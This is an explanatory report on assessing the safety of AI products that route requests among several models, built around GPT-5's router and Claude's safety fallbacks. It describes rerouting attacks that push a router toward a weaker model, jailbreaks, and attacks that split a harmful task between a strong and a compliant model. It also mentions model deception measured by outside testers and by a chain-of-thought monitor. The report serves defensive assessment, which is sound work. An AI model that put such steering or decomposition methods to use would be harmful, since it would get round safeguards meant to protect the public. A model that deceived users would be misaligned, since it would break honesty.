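# Safety assessment of AI products that route requests among several models

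## How products send requests to different models

A routed system is a product in which software decides which of several AI models answers each request. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with several language models of different size and skill behind a single chat window and product name. The models in a routed system, called its member models, differ in cost, speed and how often they give answers that break the developer's safety rules. The product's safety therefore depends in part on which model answers which request. The router is the component that reads a request and picks the model before any answer is generated.

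### One request through GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the GPT-5 models and the company's safety tests of them. It lists a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model for harder ones (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chooses between them. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long internal text before it replies, which takes time and computing power.

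ChatGPT uses a router to choose which model answers each request. The router bases this choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it would need (such as web search) and any intent the user has stated. A request to convert a recipe from cups to grams would presumably go to gpt-5-main. If the same person then pastes in a long proof and adds "think hard about this", which is OpenAI's own example of stated intent, the request would most likely go to gpt-5-thinking. After the person reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of these models, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, answer instead, so a single conversation could involve four models.

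OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, and it listed users switching models by hand, how often users preferred a response, and measured correctness. The list does not mention safety, but OpenAI introduced it with the word "including" and may have used other signals too. The company did not publish how the router turned its inputs into a choice. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an account of the launch, puts the router's architecture among the undisclosed details.

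The 2025 design is still the clearest example to learn from, but ChatGPT has changed a good deal since. OpenAI already planned at launch to combine the components into a single model. By March 2026, automatic switching between the fast and the reasoning model had become an optional setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*, which adds that many users had found the original system opaque. In the GPT-6 version, OpenAI has removed automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, so a complex request sent to the fast setting stays there even if the user writes "think harder". OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, and that it may continue a chat with another available model when a user reaches the limit on reasoning.

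### Routers, cascades and fallbacks

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys several dozen methods for choosing among models. One of the main differences among them is when they choose. A router picks a model before any model has answered, while a cascade gets an answer from a cheap model and then decides whether to keep it.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, write out the common rule for a router with two models. Call the request $x$, the cheaper and weaker model $M_w$ and the stronger model $M_s$. A scoring function $S$ gives the request a number, and the router compares that number with a threshold $\tau$:

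$$R(x) = \begin{cases} M_w(x) & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ M_s(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scoring function is usually a small classifier (a program trained to sort inputs) whose score estimates how complex the request is. It has to be cheap to run, or its cost would cancel out the savings from routing. The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$ by running the scoring function on a sample of the requests it expects. To send 20% of requests to the strong model, for example, the operator can score 10,000 sample requests and set $\tau$ so that 2,000 of them score at or above it. This 20% is the strong model's route share, which is the fraction of a stated set of requests that the model answers.

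The operator has fixed only the threshold, though, not the strong model's share of requests. If users later send longer or odder requests than the sample contained, more of them may score above $\tau$, and the share will drift away from 20% with no change to the software. This gap between the requests used to tune a system and the ones it later receives is called distribution shift.

Complexity is only one possible score. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe, a small predictor that reads a model's internal activity before the model writes anything, to estimate the probability that the cheaper model will get the answer right. The strong model takes over when that estimate is too low. On mathematics problems, with the threshold at 0.6, the pair of models matched the stronger one's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost. (The paper's label for this is a cascade. Since no answer exists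 when the choice falls, it counts as a router in the sense used above. The literature is loose with both words, and it is worth checking which one a source means.)

One threshold is not enough to choose among more than two models. UniRoute, one of the methods that Moslem and Kelleher describe, groups similar requests into clusters, measures each model's average error on each cluster, and adjusts the errors for cost. It sends a new request to the model with the lowest adjusted error for the nearest cluster. This error counts only wrong answers, so it would not show whether the model with the fewest wrong answers in a cluster is also the most likely to help with something harmful.

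A cascade needs a different kind of test, called a deferral rule, because it has an answer to evaluate. FrugalGPT, which the same survey covers, tries models in an order its developers fixed in advance using training data. After each answer, a small language model produces a reliability score based on the request, the answer, and the identity of the model that wrote it. If the score clears the threshold for that step, the user gets the answer. If not, the request goes to the next model. In AutoMix, another cascade, the cheaper model checks its own answer, and the resulting confidence estimate helps determine whether a larger model takes over.

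Neither arrangement is strictly better. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a router can choose any model from a broad pool but cannot switch models after it receives the answer, while an ordinary cascade can reconsider an answer but has no free choice of the next model. A cascade may also incur the cost of several answers to a single request.

Fallbacks are a simpler method, in which the product switches to another member model when the user has reached a limit, a model is down, or a safety check has flagged the request. The switch need not depend on how difficult the request is.

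- Usage limits produce the most ordinary kind. Under GPT-5.5, subscribers on the Plus and Go plans could send up to 160 messages every three hours, after which chats switched to a mini version until the limit reset, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The replacement can be a model that users never see on a menu. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* specify that it would not appear in the model picker.
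- Outages matter most to companies that rent models from others. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure firm that offers more than 70 models through one interface, gives a provider's outage as one of the problems such an interface has to handle.
- Safety flags drive the fallback in Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated checks on every request to its Opus 5.5 model, and on everything else the model reads, including files and search results. A flagged cybersecurity request can fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology request to Opus 5. Claude then runs the request again on the less capable model and shows a notice. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Users can turn the switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

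Real products mix these arrangements. Moslem and Kelleher find that production systems typically combine several methods, and GPT-5 had both a router and a fallback at launch. An assessor therefore has more than one path from request to answer to consider, and each path may end at a different model.

### Why companies route

The first reason to route requests is to save money. Better models generally cost more to run, and most of that spending is wasted when a small model could have handled the request. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) treats balancing response quality against cost as the whole purpose of routing, as does much of the research. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), for example, announces a router that developers can put in front of models from many companies. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that its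 classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. This figure covers finished tasks and doesn't show how often the cheaper mix of models produces something harmful.

Speed is the second reason for routing, and it matters more as products make more calls. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) may chain ten calls. In Cloudflare's example, a slow provider that would add 50 milliseconds to a simple chat adds 500 to such a chain.

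Some routers are designed to improve quality instead. Models have different strengths, so a router can send coding requests to one model and translation requests to another based on what each does well. Moslem and Kelleher conclude that a well-designed routed system can outperform the strongest single model in it.

The last motive is safety. Safety routing sends requests judged sensitive or dangerous to a member model chosen to handle them more safely. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic assesses that its Fable 5 model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system therefore sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

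A router built to save money sends hard requests to the most capable model, while Anthropic's safeguard sends dangerous requests to a less capable one. A difficult question about virology falls under both rules, so in a product that uses both, the outcome depends on which rule takes precedence. An assessor has to find out which one does, because the word "router" on a product page isn't enough to tell.

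### Routing inside a single model

Routing requests among models can be confused with mixture-of-experts, a similarly named design used in many large language models. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a learned component inside it picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and merges their results. As with routing among models, the purpose is to save computation, in this case by using only part of the network for each token. Shafran and colleagues discuss the design alongside routers as another way of directing work.

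The difference matters greatly for a safety assessment because the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are trained together as parts of one model, and a user cannot query one alone. Moslem and Kelleher make the same distinction in their survey, which covers only routing among independently trained models by a separate mechanism. A mixture-of-experts model therefore counts as one member model, and a test of it covers the experts and their internal routing together.

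It is less clear whether the same model with different settings should count as a different model. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with additional computation running in parallel, not a separately trained model. But the same model can behave differently with more or less computation, so testers should report the setting as well as the model.

### The vocabulary of testing

Model-level and system-level assessments rely on evidence from different kinds of tests. The first covers how one member model behaves, and the second covers what the deployed product does with its router, filters and fallbacks all running.

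A pinned test sends requests directly to one named member model, bypassing the router. OpenAI made this possible for some GPT-5 models by giving developers direct access to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. An end-to-end test sends requests through the product as users do, with the router and every safeguard active.

In the Claude app, under the default settings, a cybersecurity request that triggers a check on Opus 5.5 may be answered by Opus 4.8 instead. Through the API, the same request returns only a notice that the model has stopped, unless the customer has opted in to fallbacks and configured them. A tester who sees the request refused through the API could therefore easily assume, perhaps wrongly, that the app refuses it too.

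Both kinds of test can yield an unsafe rate, the fraction of answers on a stated test set that break the safety policy used for grading. OpenAI uses other language models as graders and reports the fraction of answers that don't break the policy, which it calls not_unsafe. On one set of prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and gpt-5-main 0.934, which correspond to unsafe rates of 0.5% and 6.6%. The same model can have very different unsafe rates on a set of blunt requests and a set of long, devious conversations, and neither rate measures how often ordinary users get unsafe answers.

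Those figures come from tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI inserts a request that the model should refuse into a known jailbreak and grades the result under the usual policy. In a routed system, attackers can also target the router with a rerouting attack, wording a request so that the router picks a model it would not otherwise have picked.

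An assessor usually starts by stating the claim to be tested, because "GPT-5 is safe" might refer to one model or to the whole product on a day when half its users have reached their usage limits. The assessor then lists every model in the product, including any that the menu leaves out, since a model missing from the list won't be tested. The list also records which models' traffic each filter or monitor covers. Next, the assessor tests each model separately and the product end to end, then tries to jailbreak the models and to make the router send requests to a different model. The assessor retests after changes, because continuous router training, a new fallback or a lower usage limit can cause the same request to go to a different model without any announcement.

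## Stating what a risk claim about a routed product means

When a product routes requests among several models, "the product is safe" can mean at least four things. It can mean that few answers in ordinary use break the safety policy (the average claim), or that even the least safe model seldom breaks it (the worst-model claim). It can also mean that a user who tries to influence which model answers still seldom gets an unsafe answer (the steering claim), or that a user can't complete a harmful task by splitting it among several models (the combination claim). A product can satisfy one claim but not another, and each claim supports a different decision.

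### Average traffic

The average claim starts from a single request. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the product sends request $x$ to model $i$, and let $u_i(x)$ be the probability that model $i$'s answer to that same request breaks the policy. Multiplying the two for each model, adding the products, and averaging over the requests $D$ that users really send gives the expected rate of unsafe answers:

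$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_i p_i(x)\,u_i(x)\Big]$$

An operator needs this number for decisions that affect all users, such as whether to ship a new router version or raise the threshold so that fewer requests reach the expensive model. The operator can also use it to estimate how many unsafe answers to expect in a day.

Outsiders can rarely see $p_i(x)$ for each request, so they tend to use a shortcut, $\sum_i w_i U_i$, where $w_i$ is model $i$'s route share and $U_i$ is its unsafe rate. Take again the unsafe rates from OpenAI's jailbreak tests with illicit requests, 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 6.6% for gpt-5-main. Assume, purely for illustration, that the router sends 30% of these requests to gpt-5-thinking and 70% to gpt-5-main. The blended rate is then

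$$0.30 \times 0.5\% + 0.70 \times 6.6\% = 4.77\%$$

The shortcut is right only if each model's unsafe rate is its rate on the requests it receives. Suppose half of a test set is blunt and half is devious. The fast model fails on 1% of the blunt half and 12.2% of the devious half, while the reasoning model fails on 0.1% and 0.9%. These invented figures average to the same 6.6% and 0.5%. If the router fills the reasoning model's 30% share entirely with devious requests, the product's unsafe rate is 3.21%. If it fills that share with blunt requests, the product's rate is 6.33%, even though the route shares and each model's unsafe rate on the full test set are the same.

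The two published rates and a 30/70 split are compatible with anything from 0% to 7.1%. The upper end is worse than either model alone because a router could in principle give each model the requests it handles badly. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) explain why in *False Floors*, a study of safety routers. If a product mixes models in fixed proportions without looking at the request, expected harm is linear in the proportions, so it must fall between the rates of the best and the worst model. If the router reads the request, expected harm can fall outside that range.

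The average claim also lets an operator compare the router with sending every request to one model. Bhatti and Vaddina tested a router on categories of harm that it had not seen in training. With two models to choose from, its harm rate averaged 22.3%. The best single model had a rate of 18.7% if the researchers picked it with hindsight from the test results, and 23.0% if they picked it from the training data. The router was therefore 3.6 points worse than the first baseline and 0.7 points better than the second. The second is the fair comparison because operators cannot choose a model with hindsight. The gap between the two baselines nearly vanished when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, so it is mostly due to distribution shift.

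Finally, an average can hide a group of users who fare much worse. *LatentRouter* (2026), a paper on routing among models that handle images as well as text, warns that a router may learn wrong estimates for languages or document formats that are scarce in its calibration data, and send requests involving them to weaker models. Computing $R_{\text{avg}}$ separately for each group that matters reveals these differences.

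### Why a test set is not traffic

The 4.77% figure is the rate of unsafe answers to a set of jailbreak attempts, which most people never make. Suppose one request in 10,000 is such an attempt. A million requests would then include 100 attempts, which at 4.77% would produce about five unsafe answers. The one in 10,000 is made up, but a developer could measure the real number. Without it, readers can't infer from the blended rate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

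The share of requests routed to each model may also differ between attacks and ordinary traffic. Many jailbreaks are long and strange, and GPT-5's router took complexity into account, so attack prompts may have reached the reasoning model more often than ordinary requests did. Multiplying a route share from ordinary traffic by an unsafe rate from an attack set combines measurements from two different populations of prompts.

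Developers also make test sets hard on purpose. For its GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI built its benchmark around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. The deception results for gpt-5-thinking give some idea of the gap. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of test runs designed to provoke them, while OpenAI's own monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses in conversations representative of real use. (The two also measured deception differently, so the ratio isn't a conversion factor.)

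Comparisons between models may carry over from tests to live use better than absolute rates do. On OpenAI's test for sycophancy, meaning undue flattery or agreement, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is only one case, and OpenAI designed the test to resemble production conversations. Still, it suggests that an operator can use a good test set to find out which of two models is safer, even when it can't predict how many unsafe answers either will give.

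### The least safe model, and users who can reach it

For the worst-model claim, the assessor runs the same test set $T$ on every member model with pinned tests and reports the highest unsafe rate:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_i\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

This number helps decide whether a model belongs in the product at all, including as a fallback. It doesn't depend on route shares, so it stays valid when an outage or a usage limit moves most traffic to a different model. It is 6.6% for the two GPT-5 models above, but a real assessment would also have to include the mini versions when taking the maximum.

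The steering claim is about someone who wants an unsafe answer and is willing to reword the request to get it. Let $A$ be the requests that such people bring, and $W(x)$ the wordings they could find that ask for the same thing as $x$:

$$R_{\text{steer}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\Big[\max_{x' \in W(x)} \sum_i p_i(x')\,u_i(x')\Big]$$

Both factors depend on how the request is worded, since a phrase that moves the request to another model may also change how that model answers. The formula helps an operator decide whether the models' refusals are enough protection, or whether the product also needs filters on every path, limits on attempts and account bans.

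Researchers have firmly established that users can steer a route. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three aims for such an attack: bypassing safety guardrails, running up the operator's costs, and degrading the quality of answers. Shafran and colleagues call a router's resistance to this "control plane integrity". The main policy in their formal version is a cost rule that caps the fraction of requests sent to the strong model. With GPT-5, a user who broke that rule would have reached the model with the lower unsafe rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. A successful rerouting attack therefore isn't necessarily a safety failure, and the assessor has to check which model it reaches.

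In the worked example, a user who always reached gpt-5-main would face its 6.6% rate instead of the blended 4.77%. A user who could force that route half the time, and otherwise got the usual split, would face about 5.7%. In the extreme case, a user who knows which model will fail on each request and can always reach it would face a rate of $\mathbb{E}[\max_i u_i(x)]$, which for these two models lies between 6.6% and 7.1%. Steering can therefore push the rate above $R_{\text{worst}}$, though here by at most about 0.5 percentage points.

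Persistence makes far more difference than steering does in this example. If each try succeeds with probability $q$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $n$ tries is $1-(1-q)^n$:

| Which model answers | One try | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always gpt-5-thinking | 0.5% | about 5% |
| Assumed 30/70 split | 4.77% | about 39% |
| Always gpt-5-main | 6.6% | about 49% |

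These figures depend heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. If gpt-5-main always gave an unsafe answer to 6.6% of the prompts and never to the rest, ten tries at one prompt would succeed 6.6% of the time, the same as one try. Real models presumably fall between this case and full independence, though an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than independent tries. The middle row also assumes that the product picks the route afresh for each try. If a given request always goes to the same model, the 39% becomes 36%.

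Other safeguards can cut a series of attempts short. In one contest to extract bioweapons information from gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's system blocked the attackers every four messages on average. Measuring success after ten attempts on the live product is therefore much better than calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

### Weighing unsafe answers by the harm they could do

An unsafe rate counts every violation equally. It measures propensity, which is how readily a model gives an answer that it shouldn't. It doesn't measure capability, which here means how much the answer would help someone do harm. A weak model might agree to explain a dangerous procedure more often than a strong one and get the procedure wrong. To account for this, let $s_i(x)$ be the expected harm from an unsafe answer by model $i$ to request $x$, and add it to the formula for average traffic:

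$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_i p_i(x)\,u_i(x)\,s_i(x)\Big]$$

The same weight can go into the worst-model and steering formulas.

Weighting failures by severity can greatly change a risk estimate. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in gpt-5-thinking through the API. After about 380 hours, they had reported 46 potential jailbreaks, most of which contained at least some content that broke the policy. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information of practical use for developing bioweapons, and said its monitor would have blocked those three. OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason to want an outside opinion on severity too.

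The two GPT-5 rates differ by a factor of about 13. On the same requests, gpt-5-thinking would be the more harmful model if its unsafe answers did more than about 13 times as much damage as those of gpt-5-main. That seems unlikely for abusive messages, which either model can write well. It is quite plausible for a task where one mistake ruins the result, because a flawed answer may be almost useless to an attacker. Ranking the two models by unsafe rate alone could therefore put them in the wrong order for such a task.

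However, severity is hard to grade. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) examined a common method for grading answers about dangerous chemistry, which checks for the right technical keywords. When they planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the keyword method lowered the score for only 10.5% of them. A method that compared each part of an answer with a reference answer did better, but still caught only 50.9%. It also agreed with human experts on which of two answers was more useful 88% of the time, against 75% for keywords and 72% for preferring the longer answer. Keyword grading is therefore likely to overrate a weak model that writes fluent but incorrect answers.

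Regulators also consider the severity of harm, not just the number of violations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code uses the definition of risk in the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It covers models rather than whole systems, but asks providers to consider the system architecture around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. That architecture would presumably include a router.

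### The most capable model as an upper limit

Testing every model for dangerous capabilities is expensive, so a developer might test only the most capable one and apply the result to the others. Let $c_i(t)$ be how much model $i$ could help with a harmful task $t$ if it never refused, and let $c_*(t)$ be the same quantity for the most capable model. The argument is that if $c_i(t) \le c_*(t)$ for every member model and every task, then no route can give a user more help than the most capable model could. For example, if that model can't meaningfully help a novice build a weapon, neither can any other model in the product.

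OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-5-thinking-pro. It treated the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" and did not rerun those tests. But it measured biological capability separately in the pro setting, because extra computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

The EU's Code similarly lets one assessment substitute for another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider need not publish certain summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from outside evaluation that depends on comparable benchmark performance and similar characteristics, such as architecture.

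This argument applies only to findings about what a model can do, not what it will do. The top model might be able to help with an attack but almost always refuse, while a slightly weaker model in the same product might refuse much less often and so be more dangerous. For this reason, OpenAI ran many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of gpt-5-thinking, which it had trained to comply with requests. A limit based on the ordinary version, which still refuses requests, would not reliably apply to the other models.

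The ordering also has to hold for each task, and sometimes it doesn't. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini beat gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's simulated network attacks, probably because it tended to work at greater length. The larger model isn't always safer either, since the mini model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to hard biology prompts. An assessor can still use the argument in fields where tests show a clear order, but should check that order for each kind of harm instead of inferring it from the models' names or prices.

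Even with a perfect ordering, the argument assumes that the attacker completes the task with one model.

### A user who combines models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested what happens when an attacker uses two models. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A strong model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests will do the rest. The attacker doesn't have to jailbreak the strong model, and none of the strong model's answers breaks a policy.

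In their formal version, the attacker has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and at each step picks a model and a prompt, using everything received so far. A test $r$ marks an output $o$ as 1 if it achieves the harmful goal and 0 if it doesn't, and the attacker gives up after $N$ steps. The risk is the success rate of the best available strategy $a$:

$$R_{\text{comb}} = \max_a\ \Pr\big[\,r(o_n)=1 \text{ for some } n \le N\,\big]$$

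This formula scores the completed task, whereas the other three score individual answers. A strong model with an unsafe rate of zero can therefore still raise $R_{\text{comb}}$. The set $\mathcal{M}$ should also include models outside the product, since anyone can download an open model. The result can inform decisions about whether to offer a capability, whom to offer it to, and whether monitoring has to connect a user's requests across models.

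One experiment covered 300 tasks that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers tried three Claude 3 models as the strong partner and five open models as the weak one, and used GPT-4 to grade the results. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model alone managed more than about 3%, even when the attacker split the task into steps and gave them all to the same model, so the gain came from combining models and not just from dividing the work.

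That pair showed the largest gain in the experiment. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while some other pairs gained only a few points. Other reasons for caution are that a language model wrote the tasks and another graded them, and that the researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, which might have worked better than combining models. However, a separate experiment with explicit images showed the same pattern, and there the researchers graded the results by hand without knowing which model had made them. The models are old, so the percentages won't carry over to current products, but success tended to rise as either partner became more capable. Jones and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they tried only simple strategies.

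For a routed product, the most relevant results from Jones and colleagues are those for pairs of Claude 3 models, where the attacker's success rate on the flawed-code tasks never exceeded 4%. The danger came from combining a capable model with a compliant one, so two models that both refused gave the attacker very little. This suggests that a product whose members all refuse reliably adds little combination risk of its own, although a user can still bring in a compliant model from outside. If one member refuses less, the product supplies both the capable model and the compliant one. The product may even pass work between them itself, because a fallback in the middle of a conversation can hand the strong model's answers to a weaker model. Jones and colleagues let the attacker call each model directly, so how well the method works through a router remains to be tested.

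Later studies have extended the result. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) used a weak model to split harmful questions into harmless-looking ones for a strong model and then combine the answers. The gain was larger for biology than for cybersecurity. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open model on a protected model's harmless answers, which closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), which studies attacks on cascades, concludes that testing components separately can't show how secure a multi-model system is.

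OpenAI considered part of this problem in the GPT-5 system card. It acknowledges that users might combine individually harmless information from several sessions, but rates the risk as low because novices gained no significant advantage in a test of GPT-5's safeguards. This is useful evidence about novices using GPT-5, but it doesn't show what a skilled attacker could do with a second model.

Any defence has to look at more than one request at a time. A monitor that correctly groups all of an attacker's requests can combine the answers and stop the task before it is complete. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who spread the task over accounts that the service can't connect. If the monitor groups too few requests together, it misses the attack, and if it groups too many, unrelated harmless requests look like an attack and the service blocks innocent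 users. A defence may still find a good balance between these errors against an attacker with a fixed plan and a single attempt, but not against one who can retry and learn from each block.

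## Listing the models and safeguards, and what the developer tested

To check any of these four claims, an assessor has to know which models the product contains and what evidence exists for each. Much of that evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's safety tests and safeguards. System cards are long, and a reader can easily mistake one model's result for a result about the whole product, especially when the model and product share a name. A table with one row per model helps prevent this.

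### Building the table

Each model on the assessor's list gets its own row, and a final row covers the product as a whole, with its router running.

The columns hold different kinds of evidence. Content tests use plain requests for forbidden material, without jailbreaks. Capability tests measure whether a model could help with something like a biological attack or a break-in to a computer network. Another column lists the outside organisations that tested the model. The monitoring and enforcement columns record safeguard coverage, meaning which models' traffic a given filter, monitor or enforcement process applies to. (Enforcement here means bans and other action against accounts.)

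A tick in a cell is too little information because it doesn't show whether the developer measured the model directly or inferred the result from a related model, or who did the measuring. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI test results, separates results by who produced them. Its page on GPT-5 gives the number of developer and outside results for each topic, and compares the scores that different organisations reported on the same benchmark. But the name "GPT-5" covered five models at launch, so an assessor would still have to find out which of them each organisation tested.

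The table below uses OpenAI's account of GPT-5 at launch. "Not named" means that OpenAI's description of the work in question doesn't mention the model. OpenAI may have done the work without publishing it, so an assessor can ask about any cell marked this way.

| Model | Content tests | Jailbreak tests | Dangerous capabilities | Outside testing | Biology monitoring | Account enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
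| gpt-5-main | Main text | Main text | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Appendix | Appendix | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| gpt-5-thinking | Main text | Main text | Biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Nine named organisations | All traffic | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro (a setting) | Inferred from gpt-5-thinking | Inferred from gpt-5-thinking | Biology measured | Not named | All traffic | Presumably, with gpt-5-thinking |
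| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Appendix | Appendix | Cybersecurity, coding | Not named | All traffic | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano (API only) | Appendix | Appendix | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| ChatGPT with its router | None reported | Red teaming, few results published | None reported | Prompt-injection test of connectors | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

gpt-5-main answered most questions, but its row has entries in only two columns. The row for gpt-5-thinking has the most entries. The appendix reports the standard tests for the three smaller models: two sets of content tests, the jailbreak tests and tests with images.

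### How much the two main models differ

OpenAI ran its content tests on two sets of requests. Its recent models get nearly everything right on the older set, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. The newer set, called Production Benchmarks, uses harder conversations with many turns, in several languages.

On the newer set, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3, the reasoning model it replaced. gpt-5-main did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for help with crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual-exploitation failures by hand and judged them low in severity. For threatening hate speech, it noted that its o4-mini model scored similarly, at 0.724. This suggests that gpt-5-main responded unsafely to roughly 28% of the prompts in that category, which were chosen for their difficulty.

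The jailbreak tests give the clearest comparison. These are the unsafe rates for all four categories, with each model's predecessor beside it:

| Kind of request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

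Neither GPT-5 model is more than one percentage point away from its predecessor, while the two differ from each other by 2.1 to 6.1 points. For these attacks, it mattered more which member model answered than whether the user had the old product or the new one. (Ratios between the two columns are less reliable than the differences. OpenAI rounded its scores to three decimals, so the 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.)

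The models also differ in how well they prioritize conflicting instructions. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank messages from the developer of an app, and those outrank messages from the user. In one test, a user tries to extract a secret from the system message. In another, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it unless a secret condition holds. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main got worse on these tests and said it would follow up with a fix. In a routed product, how reliably a rule in the system message works depends on which model receives the request, so an operator who checks the rule only on gpt-5-thinking doesn't know how well it works on gpt-5-main.

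Some blanks arise because a test works only on certain models. To estimate how often gpt-5-thinking deceived users, OpenAI ran a monitor over the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before replying. On OpenAI's own set of examples, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. The monitor can't be used on gpt-5-main, which doesn't reason in text, so the blank for that model isn't evidence that it deceives users less. OpenAI acknowledges that non-reasoning models may have similar problems, which are much harder to study.

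Relative improvements can also mislead someone who copies them into a table. In conversations typical of ChatGPT, the share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show how far apart the two GPT-5 models are. OpenAI compared both on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without web access, where gpt-5-main gave a wrong answer 47% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 40%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini looks the most dependable of the three by error rate alone, at 26%, but it answered only 22% of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined to answer about half.

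### Which models the capability findings cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. At GPT-5's launch, a model met the High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. In its more detailed passages on this decision, OpenAI referred to gpt-5-thinking, with or without the extra computation of the pro setting. It also wrote at one point that it was treating "this launch" as High, which might seem to cover every GPT-5 model.

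OpenAI concluded that the whole GPT-5 series fell short of the High threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on five simulated network attack scenarios, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking. Without help, the mini version solved one scenario, in two of 30 attempts, and the larger model solved none. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, the mini version solved four scenarios and the larger model two. OpenAI still considered the mini version well short of the threshold because the scenario it solved without help was easy.

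OpenAI tested biology refusals on two sets of hard prompts, and the mini version did slightly better on both. On prompts written by red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with biology doctorates, the unsafe rate was 7.9% for gpt-5-thinking and 6.4% for the mini version. On prompts filtered from production traffic, the rates were 4.3% and 3.2%. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so gaps of 1.5 and 1.1 points may mean little, but they are some evidence against the assumption that users who have reached their limit get a model with weaker refusals in biology.

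Nine named organisations tested GPT-5 from outside, and OpenAI reports their findings as findings about gpt-5-thinking:

- METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, estimated that the model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours. It thought the model unlikely to be able to sabotage AI research or to copy itself and survive unaided.
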